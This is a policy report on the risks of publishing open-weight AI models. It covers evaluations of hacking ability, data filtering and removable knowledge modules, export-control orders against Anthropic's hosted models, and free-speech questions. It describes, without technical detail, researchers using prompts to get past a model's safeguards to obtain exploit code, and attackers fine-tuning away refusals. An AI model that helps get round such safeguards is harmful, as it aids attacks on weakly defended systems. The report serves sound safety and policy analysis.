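Government evaluators have since tested stronger open-weight models, mostly as the developers supplied them. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, according to NIST, a few days before the weights came out. On a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reports. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it to and given it access.

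Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks, unimpeded by its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, behaved similarly in December, refusing none of the cyber tasks, according to AISI. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the testers did not need to alter or trick the model, and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

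A tester learns little by removing refusals from a model that refuses nothing. But a skilled user might still improve the model's hacking ability through further training, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The government results therefore show what an attacker can do with the weights on the day they are published, but not what a determined team could do after six months.

Evaluators can easily underestimate even an unaltered model. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's evaluators found that the model sometimes garbled the format of multiple-choice answers, so they had another model extract the answers before scoring. They concluded that open release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe from chemical or biological weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests that used the highest reasoning setting and ran each automated benchmark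 three times. The tests capped each response at 65,536 tokens and gave no credit for answers that the limit cut off. Someone running the model on their own servers could set a higher limit.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. Developers can instead try to erase the knowledge after training, a method called unlearning, but an attacker can often restore it with a little fine-tuning. A third approach is to keep the model from ever learning the material.

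O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted the models to know little about the biology that could help someone make a weapon, while still knowing ordinary biology. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words on a blocklist. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these words to need further checks.
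2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The second stage took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had caught, about 8 per cent of the total.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. The models largely withstood this, whereas attackers can usually undo other protections within a few hundred steps, and often a few dozen. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

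A filtered model could still read and apply dangerous information if a user attached a search tool or pasted in the relevant papers. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against supplied documents, but none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined such documents with fine-tuning.

The experiment also used small models and a multiple-choice test of harmless material that stood in for dangerous knowledge. The baseline model scored only about 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A much larger model might be able to infer some of what the filter had removed from ordinary biology.

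OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that removing only some biology data from training does little to limit a model's ability in biology. The company filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After both models had been trained in the same way not to refuse requests, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

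### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also takes dangerous knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with the virology papers and another without them, but training a leading model twice is very expensive. Researchers at AE Studio, an American technology company, and Anthropic have tried to produce both models in a single training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), they add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. The developer can later delete the module, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

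If a model's knowledge of virology is held in a removable module, a company could sell approved laboratories access to the full model and publish the weights without that module. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and gave it modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, and one training run could produce five versions of the model that would otherwise have needed five runs. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

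The researchers measured how much ability remained after a module was deleted by asking how much of an ordinary model's training would produce equally good predictions. In a simpler experiment with children's stories, the modular model reached 95 per cent on topics it had kept and 61 per cent on one deleted topic, close to the 65 per cent of a model trained on filtered data. Deleting a module therefore weakens an ability but does not eliminate it. In this experiment, knowing English and how stories work probably helped with the deleted topic too.

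Amodei, in his statement for Anthropic, cites this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. The method is still far from practical use in a model like Kimi K3, which has more than 500 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. The researchers also tested it only against a weak attacker, who fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens. They expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of a deleted ability, as would also happen with a model trained on filtered data.

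### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried removing a dangerous skill from a model near the frontier. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising, although nobody was deliberately training it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed security-related data from both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

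Moonshot then tested versions made with and without the removal. It gave each version the source code and compiled copy of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and allowed three attempts to make the program run code supplied by the model. The targets, which included the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), had their normal defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for the older and rival models.

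| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 points on K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. AISI later found that the released model matched an Anthropic model from June on simulated networks, which also suggests that it was still good at hacking.

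Still, few developers have published a comparison like this, and it isolates the effect of the removed data better than comparing two different models could. It also gives a rough worst case, since an attacker who collected similar security data and trained the released model on it might get back to about 90 per cent. A cautious regulator would therefore judge K3.1 Pro by the higher score. But Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and outsiders cannot repeat it without the unreleased version.

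The drop was small partly because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever security knowledge K3 already had. Another reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Weapons-related biology depends more on particular facts, and a filter can find the documents that contain them. The results so far suggest that data removal is more promising for biology than for hacking, although nobody has run both experiments on the same large model.

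Moonshot defends the release by arguing that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's higher score on the same test supports the claim that the marginal risk was small. But the level of hacking ability this standard permits rises as other models improve. Özcan and colleagues criticised the same problem in OpenAI's case, and the permitted level had risen a long way since gpt-oss failed on every simulated network.

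### What a regulator could demand

A regulator could require tests on altered versions of a model as well as the version the developer plans to publish. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends this for biology. The rule would have to specify what kind of attacker the tests assume, because researchers have assumed very different ones. The costs below cover only chip time for one pass through the data, assuming, as earlier, that an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent utilisation.

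| Test | Further training by the testers | Approximate cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| AISI on Kimi K3.1 Pro | None | None |
| Roland and colleagues on deleted modules | About 0.5 million tokens | 2 cents or less |
| O'Brien and colleagues on filtered data | Up to 300 million tokens | $17 |
| Wallace and colleagues on gpt-oss | Biology and hacking practice | Assumed budget of $1 million or more |

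The costs are low partly because the models are small. Fine-tuning a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on 300 million tokens would take about $260 of chip time. Collecting the text and hiring people who know how to use it would cost far more. A regulator can learn little from a claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" unless the developer states how much fine-tuning it resisted.

A reasonable rule might name two attackers, an amateur who only removes the model's refusals and a skilled team with $1 million to spend on computing. Simulating that team would roughly double the testing cost estimated earlier. Smaller developers that could not afford this could give the weights early to a government evaluator, which would run the test for them. Whoever runs the test has to guard the altered model, because it is more dangerous than the one under review. OpenAI did not release its altered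 versions.

The rule also needs a margin, because users will keep finding better ways to use the weights for years. If *s* is the altered model's score, *m* the expected later improvement and *T* the threshold, the developer could publish only if:

*s* + *m* < *T*

If the threshold is 50, a model that scores 38 would pass with a margin of 10 and fail with a margin of 15. Because old open-weight models remain available, regulators could estimate the margin by retesting models from one or two years ago with current tools and measuring how much their scores have risen.

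The evidence so far is mixed. When Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to improve gpt-oss's hacking, none added more than four percentage points. But a larger token budget helped GPT-5.3 Codex a great deal. Repeated attempts can also help, though Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker privately searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network could not.

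If a developer claims that its model lacks dangerous knowledge, the regulator could ask for evidence of four kinds:

- a description of what the developer removed and at which stage of training
- a comparison with a version that kept the material, on a smaller model if necessary
- the results of trying to teach the material back, with the amount of data and computing power
- a test in which the model has a search tool and relevant documents

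A low score alone would not show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, because the model may have refused to answer or the benchmark may be poor. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that a model can solve some tests of biological sequences from simple statistics such as their length, so those tests may be poor measures of real biological skill. The regulator would also have to ask about data filtering early, because once a developer has trained a model on hazardous documents, it cannot filter them out without repeating some of the training.

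### The objection that safeguards come off anyway

The objection that criminals will remove any safeguards that pass a test is a good argument against relying on refusal rates. For example, gpt-oss's score of zero on OpenAI's biology questions did not measure what the model knew.

Measuring a model's abilities is still useful even if anyone can remove its safeguards. Removing a model's refusals does not teach it to break into a network, and gpt-oss still could not do so after OpenAI had trained it for that purpose. The most important tests for open-weight models assume that someone has removed the safeguards. If the modified model is still too weak to add much danger, the developer has a sound reason to release the weights; otherwise, the developer learns of the danger while it can still withhold them.

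Safeguards are also useful for people who never remove them. A company that uses an open-weight model in a customer-service program usually wants it to refuse dangerous requests, and testing the published version can show whether it does. MacCarthy similarly says that the possibility of removing safety features is no reason to leave them out.

A harder objection is that every capable open-weight model will eventually fail worst-case tests, so requiring them amounts to a ban. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues. But a failed test need not block release permanently, because the developer could retrain the model on filtered data, publish a weaker one, or wait until defenders have prepared. Amodei argues that whether open models pose more risk, and whether developers can reduce it, should be settled by testing "rather than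 be decided in advance". This requires regulators to accept good results as well as bad ones, and gpt-oss shows that an open-weight model could get a good result in 2025.

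## Rules on publishing and exporting model weights

A government can use a worst-case test to estimate how dangerous a set of weights might become, but it still needs a rule about who may have them. American law has almost no such rule for weights that a developer chooses to publish. The Commerce Department came closest in June 2026, when it used export law to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days, which it could do only because the models were closed.

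### From free release to prohibition

The table lists the options from least to most restrictive. Most of them appear in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications.

| Option | Who can get the weights | Who decides | What anyone can do if the model proves dangerous |
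|---|---|---|---|
| Free release with monitoring | Anyone | The developer | Warn people and strengthen defences |
| Staged release | A growing group, then anyone | The developer, or a regulator that sets the stages | Stop before the last stage |
| Access for vetted users | Approved people and organisations | The developer or an agency | End access, unless someone has leaked a copy |
| Prior licence | Anyone, once an agency approves | The agency | Refuse beforehand, but not recall afterwards |
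| Prohibition | The developer and its partners | The legislature | Withdraw the hosted model |

OpenAI used staged release for GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November, and watched for misuse in between. Developers now more often stage releases by type of access than by model size. They first offer the model through their own service and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 over 11 days. Anthony Barrett, who commented on NTIA's inquiry, recommended waiting to publish the weights until the first stage had run long enough without substantial harm. This would catch some problems, but customers in the first stage use the model with its safeguards on, so their experience is little guide to how it would behave after someone altered it.

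Vetted access fails if a single recipient leaks the weights. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it online. If each of 100 recipients has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance that at least one leaks them is 63 per cent. A developer can avoid this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting approved users run, study or fine-tune the model there. But those users depend on the developer's permission, and the arrangement doesn't help a hospital that wants to keep its records in-house.

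Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes choosing among these options model by model. Developers would assess each model's risks under independent oversight. They would publish the less risky models and share any that could help design a biological weapon only with vetted researchers. Özcan and colleagues also want an option between fully open and fully closed release.

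A prior licence requires an agency that can judge models quickly. A ban avoids case-by-case judgement, but its effect depends on where the threshold is set. NTIA pointed out that people make synthetic child abuse imagery with models well below 10 billion parameters, the size at which its definition of a dual-use foundation model began. A ban on publishing models above that size would have missed the clearest harm from open weights so far. MacCarthy wants the government to test open models but calls banning them "a terrible idea".

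### NTIA's recommendation and what followed

In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for the time being and build the capacity to monitor them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised officials to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, then act on it, by restricting publication if necessary.

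Monitoring gives a government time to hire experts while the public uses the models. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring could also be expensive, burden small companies and force developers to disclose trade secrets. If a government first sees a danger in a model whose weights are already published, it is too late to stop publication. To act in time, it has to respond to dangers seen earlier in closed models, usually within a few months.

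The government has since done some of what NTIA recommended. President Trump revoked the executive order that led to the report, but his AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and CAISI has tested the leading Chinese ones. The government still lacks clear legal power to act on the results. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that creating an evaluator and giving someone the authority to act on its findings are separate problems, and that Congress should solve both. Without that authority, according to the essay, the government is left "reaching for ill-fitting emergency tools".

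### Published weights in export law

BIS's Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover published technology and software. They count as published if the developer makes them available to the public without restricting further distribution. Weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face fit that definition well, though a licence that restricts redistribution could make it less clear that they qualify.

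BIS can keep some material under its export regulations even after it is published. Some published encryption software remains covered unless its publisher meets certain conditions, such as notifying the government. Since 2020 the regulations have also covered certain computer files for 3D-printing guns, even after they are posted online. The regulations could cover dangerous model weights in the same way, but this would require a new rule.

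In January 2025, the Biden administration's framework for AI exports created the first control on model weights, numbered 4E091. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* explains that the framework was meant to stop China and other countries of concern from obtaining advanced closed-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted published weights because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being.

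The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there would be no reason to smuggle its weights when better ones were free. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open-weight models improved. It would have done little to restrict Kimi K3, because Moonshot trained the model in China and published it. The Trump administration dropped the whole framework in May 2025, which left no listed control on model weights, open or closed.

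### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

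On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. This applied inside and outside the United States, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

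A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Others suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. It had already ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Lawfare reported that officials did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. In July, Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

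The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted use of Mythos 5 by certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

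According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious use, to search its models for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later ones. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flags more harmless programming requests than before.

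### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials often send such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreign national in the world had no precedent.

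Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mythos 5's reported abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation names particular countries, so it is an odd basis for cutting off a user in a country it doesn't name, such as Canada.

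A larger difficulty is that Fable 5 users never receive the model, only its answers from Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress would also have little need for the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had power over remote access.

The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, based on the rules for ordinary software. Under the regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States a program's source code, the version that programmers write and read, counts as an export. Giving that person the version that only computers read does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the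 source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing that version an export, the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to a model one either.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled product. That might cover an answer explaining how to build a particular weapon part. It would not support a ban on the whole model, which also answers questions on unrelated subjects such as tax and poetry.

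An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the requirement a week later without settling the legal question. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put dangerous models in 0Y521, a holding category on its control list for items it has not yet classified. Other developers would then at least know from the published entry which abilities worried officials.

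### Why the order could not have recalled published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June and received the same letter three days later, the letter would have bound only Anthropic, which would no longer have been the only source of the model. An order against future exports ends access to a hosted model at once, because the model runs on its developer's servers for every answer. Once weights are published, the export has already happened, and people can make further copies without the developer.

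If the weights had been as large as Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes, someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could have downloaded them in about three and a half hours. If every holder had then passed on one copy every three and a half hours, more than a million copies would have existed before the letter arrived. Real copying would have been slower and more uneven, but a few copies abroad would have been enough to defeat the order.

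The government would also have had a weak legal case if the weights had been published. Published weights would probably have fallen outside the regulations, and the second ground in Lutnick's letter applies only to items that the regulations cover. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for widely distributed software even for the closed models. That argument is weaker, because Anthropic distributed the models' answers but not the software.

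The fix that ended the dispute would also have failed, because anyone with a downloaded copy could have left out the new classifier.

An order issued before publication would have had a better chance. Giving a foreign person a model's weights resembles an ordinary transfer of technology much more than giving them the model's answer does, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. The developer could still argue that publishing the weights takes them outside the regulations. Congress or BIS would need to close that gap for an order to be reliable, as BIS did for gun files. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that export controls assume an item moves from one country to another, but the government applied them to hosted models, whose weights had not left the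 country.

### Model weights and free speech

A rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing model weights could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. The outcome of a legal challenge would depend partly on whether courts consider weights to be speech.

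The closest precedent comes from encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission for the source code and his paper about it. He sued, and the district court held that both were speech, as Lawfare recounts. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its decision so it could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. Other appeals courts have since treated code as speech while allowing the government to regulate what the code does.

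Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, because programmers can write and read source code, while weights are billions of numbers that an algorithm produces and nobody can read. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against publishing dangerous weights would target what the weights do, not anything they express.

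There is, however, a serious case that weights are speech. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech", because developers build them out of human expression to model human expression. Some commenters to NTIA argued that weights communicate information to a computer, as compiled software does. That comparison only partly helps their case, because a court could accept that weights are speech and still uphold a narrow rule against a grave danger. A vague rule covering every large model would be much harder to defend.

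Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, takes the practical view that the question is unsettled, and that any licensing scheme should have First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court described the standard set in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship:

- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected.
- The censor must either approve the film within a short, fixed time or go to court.
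- The court must decide promptly.

For model weights, this might mean giving an agency 30 days to approve publication or ask a judge to stop it, with a published standard and written reasons. The *War on the Rocks* essay recommends similar limits on an emergency power, including written findings, strict time limits and judicial review. It also recommends putting the burden of proof on the government.

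These protections address much of the criticism of the June order, which came without warning, public criteria or an explanation. But if the agency missed a deadline, the developer could publish the weights permanently, so the agency would have a strong reason to go to court whenever it was unsure. Congress could make such cases less common by requiring developers to share the weights with evaluators well before the planned release.

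### Calculating marginal risk

Whether any of these restrictions is worthwhile depends first on marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

Suppose 500 criminal groups want to break into hospitals. With existing tools, each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, so an average of 10 succeed. If a newly published model raises the chance to 5 per cent, it adds 15 successful attacks a year. If an earlier open-weight model had already raised the chance to 4.5 per cent, the new one adds only 2.5.

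The first Just Security article notes that a state such as China may already have strong closed models, while smaller groups may rely on open ones. Publishing a model could therefore add a good deal to the threat from a criminal gang but almost nothing to the threat from an intelligence agency.

The Fable 5 dispute was partly about marginal risk. Anthropic tested older models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. By Anthropic's account, then, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted its product back, but other companies could check it by giving the same tasks to the same models. The finding applies only to the flaws in the report, so it does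 not show how dangerous it would be if someone bypassed all of the safeguards or if the weights became public.

The calculation has left out defenders so far. If hospitals used the new model to find and fix their own weaknesses, each group's chance of success might fall to 1 per cent. There would then be five attacks instead of 10, making the marginal risk negative. The dispute over open weights is largely about whether defenders will reduce the risk in this way, and how quickly.

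### Attack and defence in software

In their July letter, Microsoft, Nvidia and the other signatories argue that publishing model weights helps defenders. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and rehearse their responses. Outside researchers can also examine open models and improve their safeguards. They say open models would make society less exposed to failures at a few closed providers, which attackers can breach and which can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot see. The signatories include Mozilla and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Epoch's researchers later used GLM-5.3 to attack Mozilla's Firefox browser. Stout (2026) also argues, in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, that open models help defensive tools spread.

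There is good evidence that AI helps defenders find software flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair such flaws automatically. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. But the teams relied heavily on closed commercial models, so the result does not show that defenders need open weights.

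A better reason to allow open-weight models is that closed models' safeguards can block legitimate security work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the fix in June made this worse. A security engineer who asks such a model to find weaknesses in a hospital's software may be refused, whereas an open-weight model will usually do the work. Trusted-partner programmes such as Project Glasswing solve this for large organisations, but a small software company may never be invited.

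Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a stronger model than attackers, and need it first. If both sides get access at the same time, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching.

The time between the start of attacks and the repair can be written as:

exposure = time to repair − defenders' head start − time to build an attack

Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in internet-facing devices such as firewalls, and fully repaired only about 54 per cent of those flaws during the year. If attackers and defenders get a model at the same time, and attackers need one day to exploit a flaw, a typical device is exposed for 31 days. If defenders get the model 30 days earlier and use the time well, the exposure falls to one day. It would last longer for the half of repaired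 flaws that took more than 32 days to fix, and many owners never acted.

This favours a staged release over publishing the weights immediately or keeping them secret permanently. Defenders get the model first, the main software makers fix the flaws it reveals, and the developer then publishes the weights.

Developers of closed models can also see some of the attacks carried out with them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Nobody could have noticed the attacks in this way if the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers.

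### Outside scrutiny and single points of failure

The letter compares open weights to open-source software, where many people can look for faults. The comparison holds for finding faults, since researchers with the weights can study how a model works internally and test it without asking permission. It is weaker for repairing them. Programmers can usually find and rewrite the faulty lines in ordinary software, but a harmful ability in a model is spread across billions of numbers, so the developer may have to retrain the model.

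Outsiders can scrutinise closed models too. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5 without publishing or altering its weights, and Anthropic then fixed it for every user at once. But Anthropic chooses who gets deeper access, and independent audits can correct that only if the law or the company guarantees them.

The argument about single points of failure received its best support six weeks before the letter appeared, when another letter, sent to one company, took Fable 5 away from every customer in the world within hours. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept working. However, closed models are safer because somebody can turn them off, which is also why the shutdown was so disruptive. A business can limit the damage by keeping an open-weight model in reserve, and for most work that model does not have to be the most dangerous one available.

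### Attack and defence in biology

Amodei answers the letter by pointing out that defence in biology may take years. A software company can write a fix and send it to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine needs research, trials and factories. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation.

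A head start also helps defenders less against pathogens than against software flaws. When a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker learns what to repair, but vaccine makers can't learn which pathogen to expect from a model that could help someone make one. Defenders would have to prepare more generally, for example by monitoring wastewater, stockpiling masks and having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. A lag of a few months between closed and open models is too short for most of these measures.

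The evidence about how much current models help people make pathogens is less clear. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models frequently showed more biological expertise than human experts. The models showed this expertise on tests, and Anthropic's earlier trial showed that a model could improve people's written plans, but making a pathogen also takes practical skill.

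Hong and colleagues measured that skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core steps, against 6.6 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. From the combined results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

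This result counts against the claim that models of mid-2025 could enable novices to make weapons. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training or about the stronger models of late 2026. The case for restricting biological knowledge in open weights therefore depends less on demonstrated harm than on how long a mistake would take to correct. A developer that can remove that knowledge before publication, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do, has less reason to withhold the rest of the model.

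### Whether restriction moves users elsewhere

Opponents of restriction also argue that it drives people to places with less supervision. *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that ending American open-weight development would send its users to Chinese models. NTIA warned in 2024 that restrictions could push investment and researchers to more permissive countries, and that the risks would persist if those countries kept publishing weights.

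Whether a restriction moves users to less supervised models depends on what the government restricts. When it cut off Fable 5, customers who wanted comparable help with security work could switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Someone who runs an American open-weight model at home is already unsupervised, and would come under some supervision by moving to a hosted service. Customers who use an open-weight model through an American cloud company are a harder case, because they may switch to a foreign company that asks fewer questions.

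Supporters of restriction reply that switching to other models cancels the benefit only if those models are equally good. If the best American model stays closed and the best foreign open-weight model is six months behind, criminals who switch still have to use a weaker model. This reply is strong when the American model leads, but weak for a model such as Amazon's Ergo, whose users could have switched to the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

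Apart from misuse, restricting only domestic releases could leave officials knowing less about the models Americans use if users switch to Chinese ones, because officials can demand tests and reports much more easily from American developers than from Chinese developers. The first Just Security article raises a similar objection to export controls on open models. Developers would have to check who their users were to enforce the controls. This would end open access for honest users, while determined foreign users could go through intermediaries.

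## Proposals to bar Chinese open-weight models, and the reach of US law

The US government cannot order a developer in Beijing to withhold a model, so proposals to bar Chinese open-weight models apply to the Americans who use them, host them or sell products built on them. According to Zhou, the government had not imposed a general commercial ban by mid-October 2026. The restrictions it had adopted mainly covered its own systems.

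### What officials considered and what they did

Four days after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were again trying to restrict Chinese models. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had killed four plans the year before:

- The Commerce Department would add several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List.
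- The NSA and the White House cyber office would publish a warning that discouraged companies from using the models.
- An executive order would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over supply chains against the models.

This account relies on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered Axios' questions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote, on the record, that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also called Chinese distillation theft. Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that the United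 States had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

Officials have since done less than these statements suggested. The August review framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. It did sanction five Chinese companies that month, but over trade secrets that a former Google engineer had stolen, as ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026) reports.

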